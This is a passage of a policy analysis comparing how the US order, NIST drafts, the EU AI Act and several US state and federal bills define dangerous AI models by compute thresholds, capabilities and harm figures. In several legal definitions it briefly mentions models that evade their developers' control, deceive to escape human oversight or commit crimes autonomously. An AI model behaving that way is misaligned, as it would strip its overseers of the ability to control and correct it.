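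The draft asked developers to list threat profiles, each describing a dangerous ability, the people who might use it and what they might do with it. The developer would then estimate the harm and consider how much the model added to the other tools those people had. For Model C, one profile might describe a criminal group using the agents to break into hospital networks, and another might describe a more skilled group that already had its own tools. Before training a model, the developer would estimate its abilities by comparing it with similar models already tested.

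NIST warned that the connection between a model's measured abilities and the risk of harm is often unclear. An attacker may also need equipment, materials and a way to deliver a weapon, and controls on those materials may matter more than the model. Evaluators may have less time or expertise than the attacker, and a fully realistic test could be dangerous or unethical. A good score on an inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that disappears under more realistic conditions. These problems complicate any decision about whether a model meets the order's condition on harm.

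### Disagreement over the definition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, thought the definition was too narrow. In February 2024, before the first draft, its *FLI Response to NIST* proposed replacing "and" with "or" before the condition on harm, so that a model would qualify through either its design or its dangerous abilities. The institute argued that specialised or more efficient models could pose serious risks without being large, and that broad models are inherently dual-use because they may have undiscovered abilities.

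This change would solve the problem of Model B, but the definition would then also cover Model A and probably the models inside Model C. In comments on the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the conditions on self-supervision and size, or about 120 without narrow ones such as those trained solely on biological sequences. They thought few, if any, of these models posed serious risks at the time. If the definition had used "or", at least most of the 120 would have qualified without any evidence of danger.

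Schuett and colleagues were more concerned about uncertainty. Companies could easily check a model's size, but might disagree about whether it posed a "serious risk", and some might become overly cautious. They still wanted to keep some ambiguity because experts were unsure which models were dangerous. NIST could reduce the uncertainty by listing models that were likely to qualify, such as those trained with more than 10^26 operations or those above set levels of dangerous ability, and models that were likely to be excluded, such as those that only handle images. For biological design tools, they suggested applying some or all of the guidance even if the tools did not meet the definition. This would deal with Model B with fewer drawbacks than changing "and" to "or", although listing every model above 10^26 operations would bring in Model A.

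The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objected to the whole category. It argued that "dual-use" is nearly meaningless as a basis for regulation, because almost any tool can do both good and harm, and that the term implies the models are harmful. It also thought the wording on evading human control through deception or obfuscation could apply to much general-purpose AI, and even to encryption. The encryption objection is weak, because ordinary encryption software does not have billions of parameters or learn from broad data. But a large language model would already meet the design conditions, so whether the definition covered it would depend on the undefined phrase "serious risk".

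ICLE preferred rules based on observed harm, with NTIA's marginal-risk approach as its second choice. Rules based on observed harm would come too late for the first serious misuse of an open-weight model, whereas the Future of Life Institute's proposal would regulate many harmless models in order to cover dangerous ones early. With GovAI's lists, many developers would know whether their models met the definition, without either approach being applied to every model, but NIST would still have to find reliable tests for the dangerous abilities.

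NIST released a second draft on January 15, 2025, after receiving comments from more than 70 experts, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), stated that it applied to marginal risk and added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on hacking. It kept the order's definition. NIST acknowledged that people could also misuse smaller, specialised models, but did not extend the draft's scope to them.

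### After the order

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft. He used Executive Order 14148 to do so (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The Commerce Department had not finalised its reporting rule, which AGORA's entry on *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed as a proposal in November 2024. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place but ended the instruction to use it for these reports. NIST had invited comments on its second draft until March 15, 2025. No final version of the rule or the NIST draft appears to have followed.

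NTIA had already completed its report, and its definitions were still online in June 2026 on NTIA's *Glossary* page. The definition in section 3(k) also remained in a NIST publication on secure software development, SP 800-218A, after the order ended. In May 2026, NIST's online glossary cited that publication as the source for its entry *dual-use foundation model*, which reproduced the five conditions, the three examples and the sentence on safeguards.

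## The EU AI Act's category of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. It requires companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the EU to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Like the 2023 American order, the Act describes the risk by its effects on the public and uses a compute threshold to identify the models. But under the Act, developers can contest a model's classification, and officials can add models below the threshold.

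These rules were a late addition. When the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the Act in April 2021, it classified AI systems by their intended purpose. But ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, had no single purpose. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a history of several legal definitions of AI, report that negotiators argued over general-purpose models until the last minute. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models. The Council, which represents national governments, preferred self-regulation. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final Act has tiers of this kind.

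### From harm to compute

Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and customers that depend on the model.

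Like the American three-part wording, this list covers security and health. It adds fundamental rights and refers to the EU market instead of national economic security. Article 3 also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but sets no minimum for either.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so it rises whenever a better model appears. It is based on general ability, with no mention of weapons, hacking or any other hazard.

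Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, a tenth of the American figure. This total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities, and calls for an initial threshold that officials would adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks.

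A developer can therefore learn that its model is in the category without considering public health or security. But the model must first be general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the Act's definition even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can fall within it if its abilities are unusually broad. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

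### Notifying the Commission

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. If Model A's developer plans to use 2×10^26 FLOP, it has to notify the Commission before there is a model to test. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the estimation method.

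A developer whose compute estimate falls below the threshold must keep checking the total, because the Commission treats everything the same developer later does to a model as part of that model's lifecycle, even after release. For example, a company could train a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, release it, and then cross the threshold by using another 2×10^24 FLOP for further training.

For now, a developer has to notify the Commission only if its model exceeds the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the category. If a company matched the world's best models with only 5×10^24 FLOP, its model would have high-impact capabilities and so would appear to belong in the category under Article 51. But on the Commission's reading, the company would not have to notify anyone.

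### Contesting the presumption

When a developer submits its notification, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence. It would usually argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, and support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it is expected to use.

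The Commission then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and takes into account how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. This second factor would count against Model A, which is at 20 times the threshold.

The developer could instead concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that its specific characteristics make it safe. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. It considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the developer must keep managing. The guidelines' section on contesting a classification gives no example of a characteristic that would be enough.

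The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission plans to reject the developer's arguments, the developer receives a draft decision, can see the file and has a right to respond. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when the developer hears of the decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

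The timing puts developers at a disadvantage. Article 52 provides for these arguments only "with its notification", which often comes before training. Forecasts based on compute will tend to predict that a very large model will be very capable, which is the presumption the developer wants to rebut. If Model A turned out to be less capable than forecast, its developer would have better evidence after the deadline, but Article 52 does not set out a procedure for presenting it then.

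### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first three, which appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The other four, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are closer to capability and impact:

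- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This meets only one of the seven criteria, so passing the threshold does not automatically place a model in the category. The Act is unclear on whether reach alone could ever qualify a model. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, while Article 3 limits systemic risk to risks specific to those capabilities.

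Designation is fairer to developers than the presumption in one respect, because the duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer. After six months, a developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can also designate that model. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the developer.

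### Sorting the three models

| | Presumption at 10^25 FLOP | Contest or designation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, the large general-purpose model | Applies | Its developer could contest the presumption | In the category unless the Commission accepts the developer's arguments |
| Model B, the small biology model | Does not apply | The Commission can designate only general-purpose models | Outside the category |
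| Model C, the system of agents | Applies to each model inside it, but not to the system | The models' developers could contest the presumption | The models are probably in the category; the system is not |

Model A's lack of hazardous ability does not directly exclude it from the category, because its developer would have to show that the model is weak overall or safe for some other reason. A model that excelled at mathematics and translation could match the most advanced models without helping anyone make a weapon.

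Model B exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but it cannot generate language and is good at only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines exclude a specialised weather model for the same reasons. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission could apply that criterion only to a broader model that also handles them.

The EU AI Act treats Model C very differently than the American order does. Each model in Model C took 3×10^25 FLOP to train, so each exceeds the EU threshold on its own. The Act exempts some open-weight models from certain duties, but not those with systemic risk. The duties would fall on the companies that trained the models and offered them in the EU. Model C's builder would take on these duties only by significantly modifying a model, and connecting models to software tools may not count as such a modification. However, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can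 be decisive when it considers designating a model that underlies an agent. Officials could therefore consider what the models had been shown to do as part of Model C, even though the category does not include Model C itself.

### The code of practice

The Act's definition still leaves a developer to decide which systemic risks to look for. A voluntary code of practice drafted by independent experts gives developers one way to comply. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble the examples in the 2023 American executive order.

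All four risks grow with a model's abilities. In the third draft, the experts explained that they had narrowed the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They moved threats to democratic processes and non-discrimination to a second list of risks for developers to consider. The code therefore gives much less weight than Article 3 does to fundamental rights and to harm from wide use.

The code's safety chapter was also written with a small group of companies in mind. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its writers said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. They based this on the Act's comparison with the most advanced models. The compute threshold does not limit the number of companies, because any company with enough chips can exceed it.

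### Research on better criteria

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts in October 2025 to help the Commission classify models. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommended using training compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advised against using compute to track a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level. It also warned that the relationship between training compute and ability had weakened, partly because newer models gain ability from computation done while answering a question.

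Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, tried to measure ability directly. They collected the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. They interpreted this combination as general capability. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

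Score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

A regulator would choose a reference model on the border of the category and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gave a threshold of 0.99. If Model A scored 85 percent on HumanEval, 46 percent on MATH-level-5, 66 percent on MMLU-Pro and 41 percent on GPQA-diamond, its total would be about 0.55, below the threshold despite its enormous training run. Ending the tests early for weaker models would save money. A model that scored below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro, for instance, would need no further tests.

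This would give developers a much clearer way to contest the presumption. But the tests become outdated quickly. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought the best models might already have reached the ceiling on HumanEval by May 2025, and recommended revising the tests and the threshold every six months. Companies near the threshold would also have a reason to score poorly on purpose. The study suggests that a poor score would put off customers, and that the regulator's result should replace the company's if the regulator got a substantially better one with the same method.

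A general score does not measure danger, however. A category based on one could include a harmless model that is good at science and exclude a weaker one that is unusually good at hacking. Another of the studies, on safety benchmarks (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), suggests a second stage, in which evaluators would run expensive safety tests only on models that passed a capability threshold or that developers intended for high-risk uses. The study also found that standardised safety benchmarks are needed to classify models accurately.

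*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to measuring impact. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Röttger and colleagues were mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that slants its answers on a political question has little effect in one conversation, but it could shift public opinion over millions of them, even if the model is not advanced. They thought such harms less severe than the catastrophes people fear from advanced models, but "almost certainly materialising right now".

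The study proposes that companies serving many users should report monthly user numbers for each model. Officials would add up the numbers for each model, because several companies may offer the same one. Reach might start to count towards systemic risk when a model had millions of users, far more than the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII. The study leaves out labour market disruption, because that comes from AI in general and the Act regulates particular models. It also leaves out models with few users in critical places such as hospitals or financial systems.

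### The rules in late 2026

The Commission must change the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, and can add benchmarks. It does this through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that is quicker than amending the Act. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That text includes the amendments made by the Digital Omnibus on AI and marks no changes to Article 51 or Article 52, so the omnibus left unchanged the presumption, the procedure for contesting it and the power to designate models.

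The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to enforce them, including through fines, only since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Developers file their documents through a confidential system, and the article does not require the Commission to publish notifications or its reasons for accepting or rejecting a developer's arguments. Without those reasons, other developers would have trouble judging how weak a model must be to leave the category.

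### Certainty and correction

Lenhart and colleagues report that some critics of the term "systemic risk" expect major risks to go unchecked, while others fear that small organisations will struggle to comply. Much of the confusion about the term comes from the requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. For example, it is unclear whether discrimination by a general-purpose model counts, because automated systems discriminated against people long before such models existed.

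The vagueness of "systemic risk" mostly does not affect which models are in the category, because the Act sets a compute threshold. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP knows it must notify the Commission, however it interprets the phrase. The vagueness matters more when the developer then has to decide which risks to assess, and the code of practice helps with that decision.

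CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that relying on a single numerical threshold departs from the Act's original approach, which depended on how people used a system and did not favour any technology. The power to correct the result partly answers this objection. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, criticises fixed compute thresholds but praises the Act for comparing models with the most advanced ones and for letting the Commission update the threshold.

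The Act makes it easier to tell which models are in the category than to correct a wrong classification. Developers above the threshold know that their models are included by default, and most of those below it don't need to act unless the Commission contacts them. But a developer that wants its model removed from the category has to argue early, supply the evidence and carry out its duties in the meantime. As training runs grow, more ordinary models will pass 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission will have to raise the threshold or consider many requests for exceptions one at a time.

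The comparison with the most advanced models also has a drawback if the law is meant to track harm. An open-weight model that can help someone attack a power grid is no less dangerous after a better model appears. Yet it may no longer match the most advanced models, which would give its developer a stronger case for contesting the presumption. The Commission could still try to designate the model because of its impact, but Annex XIII measures impact mainly by the number of users, and a single user could carry out an attack.

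## American laws that pair a compute threshold with a measure of catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois use a compute threshold to decide which models their frontier AI laws cover, and a numerical definition of catastrophe to specify which dangers developers should look for. A company can find out whether it is covered by adding up its training compute and checking its revenue, without predicting any harm. It needs the definition of catastrophe only when it decides what to assess and report. Two federal proposals from the summer of 2026 follow the same design.

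### California's vetoed bill

The design developed in SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. In April 2024, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to have "similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The blogger Zvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, described the standard as the performance that 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so such a fixed standard would have covered cheaper and cheaper models.

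By June, Wiener had removed the capability alternative. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute at average cloud prices. Zvi thought this severely weakened the bill. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presented the cost floor as protecting smaller companies. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the number of operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million floor.

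The cost floor mattered more than the compute threshold. At the 2024 rate that Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a model needed about 1.4×10^26 FLOP to reach the floor. Model A, the large general-purpose model, would have qualified at $140 million. If cloud prices had then fallen by 30 percent, another model of the same size would not have qualified. The bill also raised the floor each year with inflation. Falling compute prices would therefore have exempted larger and larger models, while better algorithms made models of any given size more capable.

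The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August, required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The term covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity as well. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

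SB 1047 also used the three-part wording from the 2001 infrastructure law, with small changes. It defined critical infrastructure as assets whose loss would cripple "physical security, economic security, public health, or safety in the state". In SB 1047, this phrase described the target of an attack, whereas in the 2023 executive order it described what a model could threaten.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Model B, the small biology model, is one such model. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He called for rules based on evidence about actual risks, but did not propose another way to decide which models to cover.

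### Three state laws with one design

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) drops SB 1047's cost floor and its requirement that developers be able to shut models down. Most of its duties concern disclosure, and they depend on the size of the company.

Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". When it releases the model, it must publish basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions on them, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they identify capabilities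 that could pose a catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments of that risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the section on penalties names only large frontier developers.

The legislature acknowledged Newsom's objection but did not resolve it. Its findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this might require another law. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, an earlier draft told the attorney general to report to the legislature if such developers became dangerous. Extending the law to them would still have required new legislation. The final text omits the reporting requirement.

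When Governor Kathy Hochul first signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, and its measure of harm was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with one much closer to California's SB 53. The two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

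Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute threshold, revenue test and harm figures as SB 53. It also requires large frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in any state. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

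### What counts as a catastrophe

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
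- It acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers can use the list to decide what to test. The figures are less useful, because no test of a model produces a number of casualties. An evaluator can find out whether a model helps novices with one step in making a pathogen, but must then guess how many people would attempt the other steps and how many victims there would be. A developer could rarely distinguish a risk of 40 deaths from a risk of 60. The figures mainly make clear that the law covers disasters and not the many smaller harms that AI models can do.

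SB 53 excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk if the information is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This avoids the weakness of NTIA's marginal-risk approach, which could excuse each new model because the last one was nearly as dangerous. Under SB 53, a new chatbot's explanation of how to make a nerve agent can count as a catastrophic risk even if an older chatbot already explains it, but not if a textbook explains it just as well.

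Incident reports have a lower threshold, since a developer that loses control of a frontier model must report it if even one person is injured. SB 53's whistleblower section is also broader, because it applies the same casualty and damage figures to any foundation model. An employee who manages these risks at a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

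#### Economic harms

The $1 billion figure covers only property. If AI systems put a million people out of work, the lost wages would probably not count, and the layoffs would not fit any of the three kinds of conduct. SB 53 also states that a fall in the value of equity is not a loss of property, so a stock market crash would not count. Without this exclusion, a developer might have to treat any event that lowered a large company's market value by $1 billion as a catastrophe, and a fall of that size can happen on an ordinary trading day.

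Losses from disruption are less clearly covered. SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", which leaves a court to decide whether lost income is included. If a cyberattack stopped payments for a week, businesses might lose billions in sales without losing any property in the usual sense. The infrastructure program at the Department of Homeland Security counted such losses.

#### Health harms and attacks led by people

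SB 53 covers public health only through deaths and serious injuries. Unlike the infrastructure program, the law does not require deaths to be prompt, so victims of an engineered outbreak who died weeks later could count. But the harm must come from a single incident, which excludes harm that accumulates. If a popular chatbot gave bad medical advice and 500 people died over a year, each death would probably be a separate incident. Even if a court treated the deaths as one incident, the law would not cover them, because bad advice does not involve a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control.

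The definition also leaves out some attacks that clearly threaten national security. A cyberattack counts under the second item only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to write malware and personally directed an attack on a hospital network, the model's help would probably not qualify. The first item covers help given to people, but only with the four kinds of weapon it lists. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as military use.

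CSIS sees a shift from SB 1047's broad definition to a narrower one. The narrower definition is easier to apply, but it excludes most of "national economic security" and much of "public health". The EU's rules require companies to report a wider range of incidents, including serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It uses the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a company must also have more than $50 million in annual revenue to count as a frontier developer, so a university or a new company with no sales could train a model of any size without being covered.

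*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the draft keeps the casualty and damage figures from the state laws but drops the words "single incident". If AI agents stole $2,000 each from a million people, the total would be $2 billion, and a developer could no longer argue that each theft was a separate incident. The draft's definition of property also lacks the exclusion for equity, so falls in share prices after a cyberattack might count toward the damage figure.

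The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated July 22, 2026, restores both limits. It also partly closes the gap for attacks led by people by adding "cyber weapon" to the weapons that a model might help someone develop or release. The help counts only if it is not publicly available. The criminal's attack on the hospital with a model's help could fall within this definition if the software was a cyber weapon and the attack did enough damage.

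| | Who is covered | Who has heavier duties | Main measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | No separate group | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | Developers of foundation models above 10^26 operations | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
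| Great American AI Act draft | The same, if annual revenue exceeds $50 million | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue | The same figures, without the single-incident limit |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of foundation models above 10^26 operations | Two groups, based on revenue and AI spending over three years | The same figures, in a single incident |

The FRONTIER Act also applies its definition of harm to individual models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development or use of a frontier model after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Officials would therefore have to judge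 how dangerous a particular model is, as they would under an impact-based definition, but only if the model had already passed the compute threshold.

For the largest developers, licensed outside organisations would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which is the bill's standard for an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The bill gives no method for weighing a benefit such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic.

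Both proposals would override parts of the state laws. The June draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. If either proposal passed Congress, its definition could largely replace the ones in California, New York and Illinois.

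### Sorting the three models

None of these laws would cover Model B or Model C, the system of agents. Model A exceeds the compute threshold in all of them, so each law would cover its developer if the developer also met any revenue test in that law. Applying the definition of catastrophic risk without the threshold would give almost the opposite result.

| | Above 10^26 operations? | Could it pose a catastrophic risk as SB 53 describes it? |
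|---|---|---|
| Model A, the large general-purpose model | Yes | Only if older public models could too |
| Model B, the small biology model | No | Yes, if its one skill gave expert-level help with a biological weapon |
| Model C, the system of agents | No, because each model is counted separately | Yes, if the agents attacked without human oversight; probably not if a person directed them |

Model A's developer has no way to contest the model's inclusion, unlike a developer under the EU AI Act. It could explain in its public documents that the model is no more dangerous than older ones, but it would still have to publish those documents. The burden is fairly small if the developer earns less than $500 million a year and heavier if it earns more.

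Model B falls outside the definition because it used only one two-hundredth of the required compute. It is also probably not a foundation model, since its developer did not design it for general output. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 offered a capability test as an alternative to the compute threshold, but that test would not have covered Model B either, because it relied on benchmarks of general performance.

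That alternative might have covered the models inside Model C if they performed as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, neither their developers nor the builder who connected them is a frontier developer. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models but doesn't require them to.

### How well 10^26 identifies the frontier

No model on the market exceeded 10^26 operations when President Biden adopted the threshold in 2023. Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. According to CSIS, by May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that SB 53 would in practice cover only those three models and their two developers.

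This is probably an undercount. Many companies do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it from outside, and a model missing from the list may still have crossed the threshold. None of the three models is from Google or Anthropic, although Anthropic had restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model only a month earlier, after the model found thousands of software flaws. Either the list is incomplete or the threshold misses some of the most capable models. Regulators can ask developers for the figures, but outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation is correct.

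The number of models above the threshold will also grow. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and argues that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will end up covering a couple of hundred. The revenue tests in the state laws partly answer this objection. One company can release many models, so 200 models might come from a few dozen developers, and only developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have the heavier duties. But a growing number of smaller companies would still have to publish reports and notify the state of incidents.

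#### Distillation

Distillation can produce capable models that stay below the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model acquires much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. SB 53 counts the compute used for a model's original training run and for any later changes the developer makes to it. A distilled model is usually a separate model with its own training run, so the compute used for the larger model would probably not count. The EU's total is somewhat broader because it includes compute used to generate synthetic training data.

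An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tried to cover small, powerful models by including distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS connects the provision to DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 at a reported cost of only $6 million. The 2026 amendment removed the provision. CSIS thinks lawmakers probably realised that naming one technique would not cover small, powerful models made in other ways.

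#### Compute spent during use

Newer reasoning models use much of their compute to work through a problem at length before answering. Two users could run the same model on a difficult task, one for a few seconds and the other for several hours, and get very different results. The laws don't count the compute used in either run, but they do count reinforcement learning, which developers often use to teach models to reason. The threshold therefore reflects part of the shift to reasoning models, but it still misses the compute that Model C's builder uses to run many agents at once.

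As training runs grow, the threshold will cover a larger number of ordinary models. It will also miss a larger number of dangerous ones as developers learn to build more capable models with less training compute. As Arnold and Bernardo warned, raising or lowering the threshold would reduce one error but worsen the other.

### Who can change the threshold

The bills differ in who can change the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Under the June 2026 draft, the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the successor to the US AI Safety Institute) would make yearly recommendations from 2028.

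The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, also starts from 10^26 operations. It would let the Secretary of Energy propose a completely new definition, such as one that replaces compute with a capability test, which would deal with the problem of outdated units. The new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it, so a slow or divided Congress could leave the old one in force.

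The FRONTIER Act would allow faster but much more limited changes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, without going back to Congress. The bill tells the under secretary to choose levels that include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the others. But if a dangerous model appeared below the threshold, the under secretary could not lower the threshold to include it. This limit reassures small companies that officials will not extend the law to them, but it also means that only Congress could end Model B's exclusion.

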